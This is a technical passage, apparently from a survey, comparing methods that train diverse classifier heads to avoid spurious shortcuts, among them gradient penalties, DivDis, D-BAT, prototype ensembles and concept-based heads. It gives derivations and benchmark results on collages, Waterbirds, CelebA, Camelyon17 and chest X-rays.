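The researchers converted the collages to greyscale and shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels. They used separate networks with two hidden layers of 16 units each and no pretrained backbone, so the penalty compared gradients with respect to the pixels. For each test set, they reported the accuracy of the best model in the collection, averaged over five runs.

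| Models | Handwritten digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound: only this tile predicts the label in training | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 models, new seeds only | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 models, gradient penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 16 models, gradient penalty | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% |
| 32 models, gradient penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
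| 96 models, gradient penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

When only the random seed changed, all 32 models relied on the digit. With the penalty, some models specialised in each of the other tiles. In the collections of 32, the best model on house numbers scored about 79% there but only 51% on both digits and vehicles. This is good evidence that the models explain the labels differently, because the test sets isolate the feature each model relies on. However, the scores assume that the best model is always chosen for each test set, and a larger collection offers more models to choose from.

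Lee and colleagues later used the same test to compare the gradient penalty with their own method, DivDis, which trains heads to give statistically independent answers on unlabelled target data. For the main comparison, they took the results for 8 and 16 models from the 2021 paper and ran DivDis themselves. They also reran the gradient method using their own code, models that shared weights, and collages enlarged to 32 by 32 pixels. All the figures below come from their own runs.

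| Models | Handwritten digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 DivDis heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| 16 gradient-penalty models, rerun | 99.7% | 86.3% | 65.9% | 60.8% |
| 16 gradient-penalty models, shared weights | 99.7% | 50.8% | 50.3% | 50.2% |
| 4 DivDis heads, enlarged images | 96.5% | 73.0% | 69.2% | 52.7% |
| 16 gradient-penalty models, enlarged images | 99.8% | 49.6% | 52.0% | 49.7% |

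The four DivDis heads did better than the copied results for 16 models on three tiles and worse on vehicles. Lee and colleagues concluded that DivDis needs far fewer models to perform similarly. Their rerun weakens the comparison somewhat, because the 16 gradient-penalty models then did better than the DivDis heads on house numbers and vehicles and almost as well on the other two tiles. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that the original method with 96 models beat the four DivDis heads on every tile except the digit.

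DivDis had an advantage in this comparison because its heads trained with unlabelled collages in which the four tiles no longer matched, the kind of image on which the rules conflict. The gradient-penalty models saw no such images, but they had the advantage of more attempts, since each of their scores was the best of 16 rather than the best of four. DivDis also needed much less computation, with 3,496 trainable parameters in its four heads and their shared layers, compared with 54,304 in the 16 separate networks.

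The failures with shared weights and enlarged images are more informative than the small differences between the other scores. In both cases, every gradient-penalty model went back to relying on the digit.

### Why perpendicular gradients can be trivial

Two heads can have perpendicular gradients by depending on different pixels of the same handwritten digit. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) found that models trained with only the penalty did this, each depending on one pixel or a few. Enlarging a collage from 16 by 16 pixels to 32 by 32 increases the number of coordinates from 256 to 1,024, which provides more of these trivial solutions. This fits the failure that Lee and colleagues observed on enlarged images, which they suspected was caused by the number of input dimensions.

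A similar loophole exists when heads share a backbone that is still training. The backbone can copy the digit into two of its features, and each head can then read one copy. The heads' gradients with respect to those features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the penalty is zero although both heads use the digit. Teney and colleagues therefore rule out training a shared backbone with this loss. A frozen backbone avoids this particular loophole because its features can't change to reduce the penalty, and their collage experiment also worked with a frozen backbone.

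Their remedy for the pixel problem starts from the fact that natural images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow. They learn a simplified model of this variation (the "data manifold") and add a second penalty,

‖ proj(∇f(x)) − ∇f(x) ‖²

where proj keeps only the part of the gradient that corresponds to natural variation. A gradient at one isolated pixel loses most of its length in this projection and receives a large penalty. For the collages, the researchers estimated that the images vary in about 24 independent ways, and the method stopped working with more than 24 models.

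This version no longer uses labelled data alone. Teney and colleagues learned the manifold from unlabelled examples, which for the collages were the training and test images together. With these data, eight models averaged 76.2% over the four test sets. In the paper's own experiment with the 2021 penalty, eight models averaged 64.2%.

The 2021 paper reported an average of 73.7% for eight models, but the scores in Lee and colleagues' rerun average about 69%, so the results for small collections evidently depend on details of the implementation. More models seem to make the method more reliable. With 128 models, the plain 2021 penalty averaged 79.2% in the 2022 experiments.

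A final training step raised the eight models' average from 76.2% to 84.8%, close to the upper bound of 85.5%. In this step, Teney and colleagues switched off both penalties and gave each pixel only to the model with the largest gradient there, replacing it in the other models' inputs with random values from other images. This suits collages, where each feature has its own region, but it would help less if two features occupied the same pixels, as a bird's shape and feather colour do.

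### Results on photographs

The gains are smaller outside the collages. The 2021 paper used a dataset of six activities in which the usual setting changes between training and testing, for example from climbing on rock to climbing on ice. The penalty raised the accuracy of the best of 64 heads from 64.9% to 67.1%. A simpler penalty on the size of each gradient reached 67.0%, so this result is little evidence that diversity itself helped.

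A second experiment separates the two effects better. Teney and colleagues trained 64 heads on cartoons, sketches and photographs, chose the one that did best on paintings, and tested it on detecting horses and people in a different collection. The AUC rose from 0.746 to 0.797 with the gradient penalty, while the penalty on gradient size gave 0.741. Because the head was chosen on one collection and tested on another, it can't have been selected merely because it happened to suit the test images.

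Lee and colleagues found no benefit from the 2021 method on Waterbirds-CC, where bird and background match in every labelled photograph. Their implementation had a worst-group accuracy of 33.4%, about the same as the 34.8% of an ordinary ensemble. However, they trained only two models, while the 2021 paper's collage results used at least eight.

With the manifold penalty added, the 2022 method did better on real-world data. Its heads were linear classifiers on the frozen features of a network trained on the Camelyon17 tissue images. A head trained the standard way reached 68.4% accuracy on images from the new hospital. The best of 12 heads reached 74.6% with perpendicular gradients alone and 81.6% when the researchers also restricted the gradients to the manifold. They used the test labels to pick the best head. They also found that accuracy on 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, tracked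 accuracy on all of them almost perfectly.

In a test on questions about photographs, they measured explanations more directly, by comparing the image regions that Grad-CAM marked as relevant for each of three models. The correlation between models fell from 0.68 with ordinary training to 0.59 with both penalties, and the best model's accuracy on questions with unusual answers rose from 66.5% to 72.5%. Making the gradients perpendicular without the manifold penalty lowered the correlation slightly further, to 0.57, but accuracy reached only 67.1%, so models that use more varied regions do not necessarily use more useful ones.

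### Prototypes for parts of a class

Newer methods make the heads differ in something other than their gradients. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) trains a backbone in the standard way, freezes it, and replaces its head with 15 small classifiers. Each classifier has one prototype per class, a point in feature space, and gives a class a higher probability the closer its prototype is to the image's features. The final prediction is the average of all 15 classifiers' outputs.

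Training each classifier on a different random sample of the data helps keep the prototypes apart, as does a penalty equal to the sum of the absolute dot products between prototypes of the same class. The penalty is smallest when the prototypes are perpendicular, much as in the gradient methods, but it compares positions in feature space rather than how the classifiers respond to a change in the input.

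The method needs no unlabelled images, but its prototypes train on labelled validation data that standard training had not used. Worst-group accuracy rose from 77.9% to 94.1% on Waterbirds, from 66.5% to 84.6% on CelebA, and from 66.5% to 70.9% on MultiNLI. The prototypes behind these figures were trained without group labels, but the paper also describes tuning the method by worst-group accuracy on part of the validation data, which would require group labels.

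Most of the gain probably comes from replacing the head and training it on new labelled data, not from diversity. To and colleagues found that using 15 prototypes per class instead of one raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 3.7%, in relative terms, over four datasets. On Waterbirds, the full method's relative improvement over standard training was about 21%. Diversity did matter to the smaller gain from extra prototypes, because adding more soon stopped helping when they all trained on the same sample.

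The evidence that prototypes give different explanations is weak. The photographs closest to each landbird prototype shared a theme, such as birds on land or birds in water, but To and colleagues named these themes by hand. In a separate analysis, which they describe as qualitative, ChatGPT examined the photographs closest to each prototype and found consistent patterns such as habitat and pose. Even if the themes are real, a prototype for landbirds in water covers one part of a class and does not provide a second rule for the whole task. The main results measure only the averaged answer, which improves whenever the classifiers make different errors. None of the nine test sets has the complete correlation of Waterbirds-CC, so the experiments do not show whether any single prototype classifier would rely on the bird when the labels never separate it from the background.

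### Heads that use different named concepts

Feng and colleagues use networks that predict the label from a list of named concepts, and they train these networks directly to give different explanations. They freeze a shared backbone and give each of ten models its own adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights inserted throughout the backbone. This lets each model detect the concepts in its own way, whereas an ordinary extra head could only reweight the same features. Training reduces the largest label loss and the largest concept loss among the ten models, so that no model does much worse than the others. It also penalises the average cosine similarity between the models' lists of concept scores.

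Under this penalty, the models can all be right about which concepts are present and still differ in which ones they emphasise, because any positive score means that a concept is present. If two concepts are present and one model scores them (5, 1) while another scores them (1, 5), both models are right, and the cosine similarity between their scores is only 10/26, or 0.38.

To check that this changes the explanations, Feng and colleagues listed the ten concepts that contributed most to each model's predictions and counted the distinct concepts across all the lists. They included only models whose combined error on labels and concepts was close to that of a reference model.

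| Dataset | Retraining with new seeds | Separate adapters with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Animals (AwA2) | 43 | 59 |
| Bird species (CUB) | 51 | 63 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 36 | 61 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 36 | 57 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 6 | 6 |

The approach reaches its limit on CelebA, where the researchers supplied only six concepts and both methods used all of them. On the animal data, individual models recognised beavers in different ways. One mostly ruled out traits such as "stripes" and "desert", another relied on gnawing teeth and small size, and a third gave some weight to "jungle", which the researchers classed as a spurious cue. With the adapters, training ten models on this data took 2.8 gigabytes of memory, compared with 37 for ten full networks.

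A person can inspect how these explanations differ. The method needs more information than the others here because it trains on concept labels. If nobody has listed the chest drain as a concept, this penalty can't produce one model that uses the drain and another that ignores it.

Eerlings and colleagues (2026) take a lighter approach, rescaling and shifting a network's intermediate features. Feng and colleagues group this with retraining from new seeds and switching off random units, and argue that such methods often yield models that rely on similar features. Their experiments included the other two methods but not this one, so they did not test that claim on it. Rescaling can change how strongly a network depends on a feature it already has, and therefore which errors it makes. Showing that the changed network explains the labels differently would still require a test like the collages,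 in which only one feature at a time predicts the label.

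## Training heads to disagree on unlabelled examples

With unlabelled target data, training can compare the heads' answers directly on examples where the rules conflict. In 2022, Lee and colleagues developed DivDis, named after its two stages, "diversify" and "disambiguate", and at about the same time Pagliardini and colleagues developed D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training). Both methods add a penalty computed on unlabelled examples to the ordinary loss. DivDis trains all its heads at once and penalises any statistical link between their answers. D-BAT trains separate networks in turn and penalises each new network for agreeing with the earlier ones.

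### The three terms of the DivDis loss

A DivDis network has one backbone and a few linear heads, two in most of the experiments. Each training step uses one batch of labelled source examples and one batch of unlabelled target examples.

On the source batch, every head fᵢ receives the usual cross-entropy loss:

L_source(fᵢ) = average of −ln pᵢ(y | x)

where pᵢ(y | x) is the probability that head i gives to the correct label. This term keeps the heads valid.

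The target batch has no labels, so the second term uses only the heads' predictions. Let ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ be the classes that two heads predict for a random target example. The penalty is their mutual information:

L_MI(f₁, f₂) = Σ_a Σ_b p(ŷ₁ = a, ŷ₂ = b) ln [ p(ŷ₁ = a, ŷ₂ = b) / ( p(ŷ₁ = a) p(ŷ₂ = b) ) ]

Mutual information measures how much knowing one head's answer helps predict the other's. It is zero when the two answers are independent, and its unit is the nat when computed with natural logarithms. To estimate it, the program averages each head's probabilities over the batch to get p(ŷ₁ = a) and p(ŷ₂ = b). For the joint probability, it multiplies the two heads' probabilities on each example and averages the products.

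In the quadrant problem, suppose the target points cover all four quadrants evenly. The vertical and horizontal rules produce each of the four possible pairs of answers on a quarter of the points, so their mutual information is zero. The vertical and diagonal rules agree on three quarters of the points, and their mutual information is 0.13 nats. Two copies of the same rule have a mutual information of 0.69 nats. Minimizing the penalty therefore rotates the two boundaries away from each other, while the source loss keeps them from entering the labelled quadrants.

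A head can also make the penalty zero by giving every target example the same class, because a constant answer reveals nothing. If the network can distinguish source from target examples, such a head can still be accurate on the source. The third term discourages this:

L_reg(fᵢ) = Σ_a p(ŷᵢ = a) ln [ p(ŷᵢ = a) / p(a) ]

Here p(a) is the share of class a that the developer expects in the target data. Lee and colleagues suggest using the share in the source labels if the source and target shares are likely to be similar. With two equally common classes, the penalty is 0.69 for a head that puts every example in the same class and 0.08 for a head that divides the examples 70 to 30.

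The full objective is a weighted sum:

Σᵢ L_source(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ)

The developer chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂. Lee and colleagues set λ₁ to 10 in most experiments and to 1,000 for MultiNLI-CC. They treat the last term as optional. Leaving it out lowered worst-group accuracy from 82.4% to 77.5% on Waterbirds-CC, but it made almost no difference on two of the four CelebA versions. One training step takes roughly twice the time and memory of an ordinary step because the network processes two batches.

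Gradient descent on this loss changes the backbone as well as the heads. Copying the digit into two features can get around the gradient penalty, but it doesn't lower the DivDis penalty. Two heads that read separate copies still give the same answers on target examples, so their mutual information stays high.

Training on the quadrant problem has two phases. For about the first 100 steps, the source loss falls, the mutual information rises, and the two heads draw similar boundaries. Then the mutual information also falls, and the heads separate into a vertical and a horizontal rule. In another run, with 20 heads, the boundaries spread across the whole range of valid lines, including the diagonal. Lee and colleagues also added noise to the horizontal coordinate so that the vertical rule could no longer fit the source data perfectly, but one of the two heads still learned that rule.

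### Deriving D-BAT from a worst case

Pagliardini and colleagues start from a bound on how wrong a network could be. Suppose a network h₁ fits the source labels, and call the intended rule h*. The bound is on L_target(h₁, h*), the loss of h₁ on target data when h* supplies the labels. Nobody can measure this loss, because the target examples have no labels.

The derivation assumes that h* also fits the source as well as any model can. It then belongs to the set V of valid rules, and the loss of h₁ can't be larger than its greatest disagreement with any rule in that set:

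L_target(h₁, h*) ≤ max over h₂ in V of L_target(h₁, h₂)

The right-hand side contains no unknown labels. The source labels determine which rules are in V, and the unlabelled target examples are enough to compare the rules' answers. The rule in V that disagrees most with h₁ gives the maximum.

For example, suppose that h₁ is the horizontal rule in the quadrant problem and that all the target points lie in the two unlabelled quadrants. The diagonal rule disagrees with h₁ on half of these points and the vertical rule disagrees with it on all of them. The bound is therefore 100%, so h₁ could be wrong everywhere. If we add the vertical rule as h₂, exactly one of the two rules is right on each point, so at least one is right on at least half the points, whatever the true labels are. Half is no better than guessing, so although the bound is a good reason to look for rules that disagree, it doesn't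 guarantee that either rule will be the intended one.

The bound also assumes that h*, the intended rule, is in V. With the dermatologists' ink marks, h* may be outside V, in which case the bound does not apply to it.

Two changes turn the bound into a training loss. Pagliardini and colleagues minimise a measure of agreement, A, rather than maximise disagreement. They also replace the strict requirement that h₂ be in V with the ordinary source loss. The second network then minimises

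L_source(h₂) + α · (average of A(h₁, h₂) over target examples)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. For two classes, the agreement on one example is

A(h₁, h₂) = −ln [ p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ]

and p₁(0) is the probability that h₁ gives to class 0. The expression in brackets has a simple meaning. If we drew one label at random from each network's probabilities, it would be the chance that the two labels differ.

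When there are more than two classes, the procedure keeps the class to which one network assigns the highest probability, merges the others into a single class, and applies the same formula.

The first network, h₁, trains on the source data in the standard way. Its weights then stay fixed while a second network trains on source examples, with the penalty for agreeing with h₁ on target examples. A third network's penalty would be the average of its penalties against the first two, and so on.

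### The theorem on two equally predictive features

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the second feature in a very small example. Every input has two binary features, C and S, such as the colour and shape of a digit. C, S and the label Y are all 0 in half the source examples and all 1 in the other half. The first network has learnt to use only C, so it predicts class 1 exactly when C = 1. The target examples are the two combinations of C and S that never occur in the source data.

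| C | S | Where it occurs | First network | What the loss requires of the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Source, labelled 0 | 0 | 0, to fit the label |
| 1 | 1 | Source, labelled 1 | 1 | 1, to fit the label |
| 1 | 0 | Target | 1 | 0, to disagree |
| 0 | 1 | Target | 0 | 1, to disagree |

The agreement penalty for the second network is

½ [ −ln p₂(0 | C = 1, S = 0) − ln p₂(1 | C = 0, S = 1) ]

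Its minimum is zero, when both probabilities are 1. The last column of the table then equals S in every row, so the second network uses S and ignores C.

The proof depends on the target data containing what Pagliardini and colleagues call "counterfactual correlations", meaning combinations of features that the source lacks. They expect D-BAT to find varied features whenever the target data are diverse enough in these combinations. The proof makes the stricter assumption that C and S differ in every target example. If they were equal in one, the second network would have to contradict the first on an example that looks exactly like a labelled one. The first network gives its answer probability 1, so the penalty would be infinite if the second gave the correct label there. This is how D-BAT can arrive at the reversed horizontal line that Benoit and colleagues found in the quadrant problem when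 the target covered all four quadrants.

The theorem also leaves out most of what makes real images difficult. The second network receives only two numbers, so using S is the only way to satisfy all four rows. Given photographs, it could instead use any feature that separates the same examples, or a mixture of several.

### The two penalties on the same heads

The table below shows how the penalties differ on pairs of heads whose relationship is known. Each head predicts each class on half of the target examples. "Certain" means the heads give their chosen class a probability of 1, and "90%" means they give it 0.9.

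| Pair of heads | Examples with different answers | Mutual information, certain | Mutual information, 90% | D-BAT penalty, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0% | 0.69 | 0.22 | 1.71 |
| Independent | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Opposed | 100% | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

When two heads are identical and certain, the joint probabilities are ½ for (0, 0) and ½ for (1, 1), whereas independence would give ¼ to each. The mutual information is therefore ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 2 = 0.69. Opposed heads have the same two probabilities on (0, 1) and (1, 0), so their mutual information is also 0.69. For D-BAT, labels drawn at random from the predictions of two identical heads at 90% differ with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the penalty is −ln 0.18 = 1.71. For opposed heads, the probability is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the penalty is −ln 0.82 = 0.20. Independent heads agree on half the examples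 and disagree on the other half, so their penalty is the average of 1.71 and 0.20.

DivDis pushes heads to disagree on half of a balanced target set, while D-BAT pushes them to disagree on all of it. Daniels and colleagues show that the true pair of rules is guaranteed to have the lowest possible loss only when the mix rate suits the method, typically 0.5 for DivDis and 1 for D-BAT.

This difference is behind a dispute between the two original papers. Lee and colleagues prefer independence because a head and its inverse also satisfy complete disagreement. Pagliardini and colleagues reply that mutual information is "theoretically the wrong measure". In their version of the quadrant problem, the vertical and horizontal rules give opposite answers on every target point, so their mutual information is at its maximum. If the first head learns the horizontal rule, minimising mutual information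 leads the second to the diagonal, while maximising disagreement leads it to the vertical rule. Their calculation is correct, but they placed target points only in the two unlabelled quadrants. Lee and colleagues placed them in all four, where the same two rules are independent and their mutual information is zero. The better measure therefore depends on the target data.

Pagliardini and colleagues' second criticism is that DivDis needs batches large enough to estimate how the heads' predictions depend on each other. DivDis uses mutual information, which is a property of a whole set of predictions. With a batch of one example, the estimated joint probability is the product of the two heads' probabilities, so the estimated mutual information is zero however closely the heads agree. D-BAT's penalty is a sum over separate examples, so even a small batch gives a sensible value.

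Neither loss does much to stop a head from being undecided. If a head gives both classes a probability of 0.5 on every target example, its mutual information with any other head is zero. Its average prediction is also evenly balanced, so the third DivDis term may be zero as well. Under D-BAT, an undecided head has a loss of ln 2 (about 0.69) on each example, which is less than the average of 0.96 for a confident head that disagrees on half of them. Daniels and colleagues point out that DivDis has no term that favours confident predictions. They argue that its boundaries can therefore lie between two human concepts, and they report relatively poor accuracy on realistic data when they score the heads on both concepts.

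### Training together or in turn

The same disagreement penalty can be used whether models are trained together or one after another. Benoit and colleagues showed this with DivDis-Seq, which uses the DivDis loss but trains the models in sequence. In the quadrant problem, when the data covered the target quadrants evenly, both DivDis and DivDis-Seq found the vertical and horizontal rules.

Pagliardini and colleagues first derived a joint version of D-BAT, in which h₁ and h₂ share one loss, but found its training unstable. It worked in some experiments, including a two-dimensional problem with one easy and one hard feature. There the two networks differed, but both had more complicated boundaries than necessary, and neither was the simple rule that ERM finds. Training the models one after the other always keeps the ERM solution as the first model, which Pagliardini and colleagues consider important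 because the simplest rule may be the intended one.

Keeping the ERM solution is less useful when no rule is much simpler than the others, because ordinary training then tends to find a mixture. If the first model in the quadrant problem is the diagonal, the vertical and horizontal rules each contradict it on half of the unlabelled points. The second linear model can then find only one of them, so a developer who stops at two models has one clean rule and one mixture. Daniels and colleagues found that D-BAT often did poorly in their experiments, which they suspect happened on datasets where neither concept was much simpler than the other.

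Joint training avoids this dependence on the first model, because every head can keep changing during training. It also takes less compute, because each extra D-BAT model is a complete network with its own training run.

A possible advantage of separate networks is that each new D-BAT network can build its own features, while all the DivDis heads have to share one set. Pagliardini and colleagues object to methods with a fixed, pretrained backbone because the heads can't recover a feature that the backbone has discarded. This objection applies less to DivDis, because its backbone keeps training and can develop a new feature if that lowers the penalty.

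### Accuracy when the correlation is complete

DivDis made its largest gains on data with no counterexamples. Lee and colleagues compared its worst-group accuracy with that of ERM and of Group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method for lowering the worst group's loss.

| Task (label / unintended feature) | ERM | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC (bird / background) | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
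| CelebA-CC (open mouth / lipstick) | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA-CC (attractive / smiling) | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA-CC (wavy hair / high cheekbones) | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA-CC (heavy make-up / big lips) | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| MultiNLI-CC (inference / negation words) | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

DivDis did best on five of the six tasks and worst on the remaining one, which used wavy hair and high cheekbones.

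DivDis had an advantage in this comparison because it trained on the unlabelled target validation set, in which the two features no longer match. Neither ERM nor Group DRO saw these images. Lee and colleagues also used 16 labelled target examples to choose which of the two heads to keep. They acknowledge that the other methods were bound to struggle without counterexamples.

To test whether the target labels alone explain the gain, the researchers also used them to choose the better member of an ordinary two-model ensemble. This raised the ensemble's result on Waterbirds-CC only from 34.8% to 36.0%, evidently because both independently trained models relied on the background. DivDis with four target labels also beat two other methods that trained on 128. The 82.4% that DivDis reached must therefore come mostly from training on unlabelled target data.

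The gain over ERM is probably smaller than it looks in the table, because 7.0% is a very low starting point. When Benoit and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original code, ERM reached 30.1%, DivDis 70.5% and D-BAT 67.7%. They always counted the better head. They used the standard version of Waterbirds, whereas Lee and colleagues had rebuilt the dataset from scratch, and they switched off the random image changes that DivDis normally applies during training. An improvement of about 40 points is still very large, but it depends heavily on the backbone. Both methods stayed at 25% or below when the same network started without pretraining.

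Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on three artificial datasets in which two features are completely correlated during training. In the first, every digit has its own colour, so either colour or shape predicts the label. The other two pair digits with clothing or with vehicles. In the test data, the label follows the harder feature and the easier one is random. For each dataset, they tried two kinds of unlabelled data, one from the test distribution and one containing different objects, such as frogs and cats in place of cars and trucks.

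| Dataset | ERM | D-BAT, unlabelled test data | ERM, second setup | D-BAT, other unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 27.1% | 90.1% |
| Digits and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 52.9% | 89.0% |
| Digits and vehicles | 50.0% | 73.3% | 50.0% | 58.0% |

For coloured digits, the second setup used only the digits 0 to 4 for training and testing, and 5 to 9 in random colours as the unlabelled data. This reduced the number of classes from ten to five, which explains why ERM scored higher.

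On every dataset, ERM did little better than guessing and D-BAT improved on it. The result on coloured digits is especially convincing. The second network had never seen a labelled 7, yet disagreeing with the first network about 7s in random colours was enough to make it recognise shapes rather than colours. The vehicles were much harder, and the gain shrank from 23 points to 8 when the unlabelled pictures contained no cars or trucks. DivDis reached just over 75% on a very similar dataset of digits and vehicles.

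D-BAT also used information that ERM training can't, because its second network was trained with unlabelled examples that break the correlation. Pagliardini and colleagues then chose whichever of the two networks was more accurate on labelled validation data in which the easy feature was random. Such labels don't help an ERM network that has learned only colours.

### Accuracy on less artificial data

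The benefits are less consistent when the source data contains counterexamples or when the shift occurs naturally. Pagliardini and colleagues report that D-BAT raised accuracy on the original Waterbirds from 86.0% to 88.7%. These figures can't be compared with the results on Waterbirds-CC because they aren't worst-group accuracies.

DivDis reached 85.6% worst-group accuracy on the original Waterbirds, slightly below the 86.7% of JTT, a method that trains a network twice and gives more weight the second time to examples it got wrong. On CelebA, DivDis was far behind, with 55.0% against 81.1%. Each method's settings were chosen by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels. Lee and colleagues emphasise the comparison with settings chosen by average accuracy instead, in which JTT fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, while DivDis scored 81.0% and 55.0%. DivDis is thus more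 attractive if the developer doesn't know the groups, and less so if group labels are available and the source data has counterexamples to learn from.

Training models to disagree brought no clear gain on Office-Home, a dataset of pictures of 65 kinds of household and office object in four styles. Pagliardini and colleagues trained on product photos and clip art and tested on real-world photographs. D-BAT changed the accuracy from 50.4% to 51.1%, a difference within the variation between runs. With drawings and paintings as the unlabelled data, ERM and D-BAT both scored 51.7%. Benoit and colleagues later got 58.3% for ERM, 58.2% for D-BAT and 55.9% for DivDis. One likely reason is that Office-Home has no single shortcut for a second model to avoid. The second model can also disagree by predicting any of the 64 other classes, so the requirement to disagree gives little indication of which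 feature to use.

The results on the Camelyon17 tissue images are much better. D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3% to 93.1% with unlabelled images from the test hospital, and to 88.8% with unlabelled images from another hospital. However, Pagliardini and colleagues found that the best penalty weight was α = 10⁻⁶. At that weight, the penalty adds less than two millionths to the loss on an image where two networks agree with 90% confidence, so it is unclear how much of the 13-point improvement comes from disagreement.

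DivDis scored 90.4% on the same dataset. Lee and colleagues give no ERM figure, but they compare DivDis with five other methods that use unlabelled data. The best, NoisyStudent, trains a new network on an earlier network's predictions and scored 86.7%. The other four scored between 67.7% and 77.9%. DivDis used the benchmark's unlabelled validation images, which according to Pagliardini and colleagues come from a different hospital than the test images. Its score is therefore best compared with D-BAT's 88.8%, though the two methods used different backbones.

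The chest X-ray experiment tests the original worry about drains most directly. Lee and colleagues trained two DivDis heads to detect pneumothorax in the CXR14 X-rays. They compared the chosen head with ERM and pseudo-labelling, which trains a network on its own predictions for unlabelled X-rays.

| Method | AUC, all films | AUC, cases with a drain | AUC, cases without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
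| ERM | 0.828 | 0.904 | 0.717 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 0.835 | 0.904 | 0.721 |
| DivDis | 0.836 | 0.902 | 0.737 |

The pattern is what one would expect if the chosen head relied somewhat more on the lung and somewhat less on the drain. Pseudo-labelling accounts for only 0.004 of the 0.020 improvement on cases without a drain, so access to unlabelled films does not fully explain it. But the gap between cases with and without a drain only shrank from 0.187 to 0.165. DivDis also needed information that a hospital would rarely have, because somebody has to mark the drains to build an unlabelled set with equal numbers of films with and without one. The drain is an incomplete shortcut in these films, which may be why separating the two rules helped much less than it did on Waterbirds-CC.

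### When source and target are easy to tell apart

Pagliardini and colleagues describe a weakness that follows from D-BAT's loss. If source and target images look different, the second network can recognise which set an image comes from and reverse the first network's answer only on the target, using the difference between the sets as a new shortcut. According to Pagliardini and colleagues, this happens when telling source from target is easier than learning to use a different feature.

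When the unlabelled pictures showed frogs and cats, the result on digits and vehicles was weak, perhaps partly because the network could detect that a picture had no car or truck and the heads could disagree only on those pictures. A visible difference between the labelled and unlabelled sets isn't always harmful, since the result on unfamiliar coloured digits was excellent, perhaps because shape was easy enough to learn.

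DivDis can have the same problem. A head could classify source photographs by their background and target photographs by some unrelated feature, such as brightness. Its answers on the target photographs would be independent of the background head's and balanced between the classes, but it would not have learnt anything about birds.

Pagliardini and colleagues found that larger networks needed a smaller α. Their explanation is that a large network can easily fit the target examples individually and disagree on them for no useful reason. They also preferred a small α when the target resembled the source. On Camelyon17, for example, the first network was right on about 80% of the target images, so a second network that contradicted it on every image would have been right on only about 20%. The best value of α ranged from 1 to 10⁻⁶ across their experiments, and they chose it for Camelyon17, Waterbirds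 and Office-Home by accuracy on labelled validation data.

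## How often two explanations should disagree

Both 2022 losses have a built-in mix rate, which is 1 for D-BAT and, when the two classes are equally common, 0.5 for DivDis. The real mix rate depends on where the target data come from. If only one bird in ten appears in unusual surroundings, either penalty pushes the heads to disagree far more often than the bird and background rules do.

### Two losses, two boundaries

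Benoit and colleagues worked out the consequences for the quadrant problem, where the vertical rule is the intended one. They compared D-BAT with DivDis-Seq, the sequential version of DivDis, so that only the penalties differ. Each method already has the horizontal rule as its first model and looks for a second among the straight lines through the centre.

The unlabelled points always fill the upper right and lower left quadrants, where the vertical and horizontal rules conflict. To lower the mix rate r, Benoit and colleagues add unlabelled points in the labelled quadrants, where the two rules agree. These points fill a strip of each labelled quadrant next to the vertical axis. Each strip is (1 − r)/r wide, so it vanishes at r = 1 and fills its quadrant at r = 0.5.

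At r = 1, D-BAT finds the vertical rule, which contradicts the horizontal rule on every unlabelled point. The horizontal rule with its answers reversed, and all the downward-sloping lines between that and the vertical rule, also contradict the horizontal rule on every unlabelled point, but the source loss excludes them because each gets some or all of the labelled points wrong. DivDis-Seq finds the diagonal, which agrees with the horizontal rule on half the unlabelled points.

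At r = 0.5, DivDis-Seq finds the vertical rule, because that rule now agrees with the horizontal one on exactly half the points. D-BAT instead finds the reversed horizontal rule, the only line that still disagrees with the first model on every point.

A short calculation gives the DivDis-Seq boundary for the mix rates in between. The two halves of the square mirror each other, so the upper half is enough. It contains a strip with area (1 − r)/r and the unlabelled quadrant with area 1. The second rule agrees with the horizontal rule on the whole strip and on a triangle to the left of its own boundary. If the boundary makes an angle β with the horizontal axis, the triangle's area is ½ cot β. The two rules must agree on half of the total area, so

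(1 − r)/r + ½ cot β = ½ [1 + (1 − r)/r]

and therefore cot β = 2 − 1/r. The table gives the resulting accuracy on points spread evenly over the whole square.

| Mix rate | Second D-BAT model | Accuracy | Second DivDis-Seq model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vertical | 100% | Diagonal, at 45° | 75% |
| 0.75 | Past the vertical | Between 50% and 100% | Line at 56° | 83% |
| 0.5 | Horizontal, reversed | 50% | Vertical | 100% |

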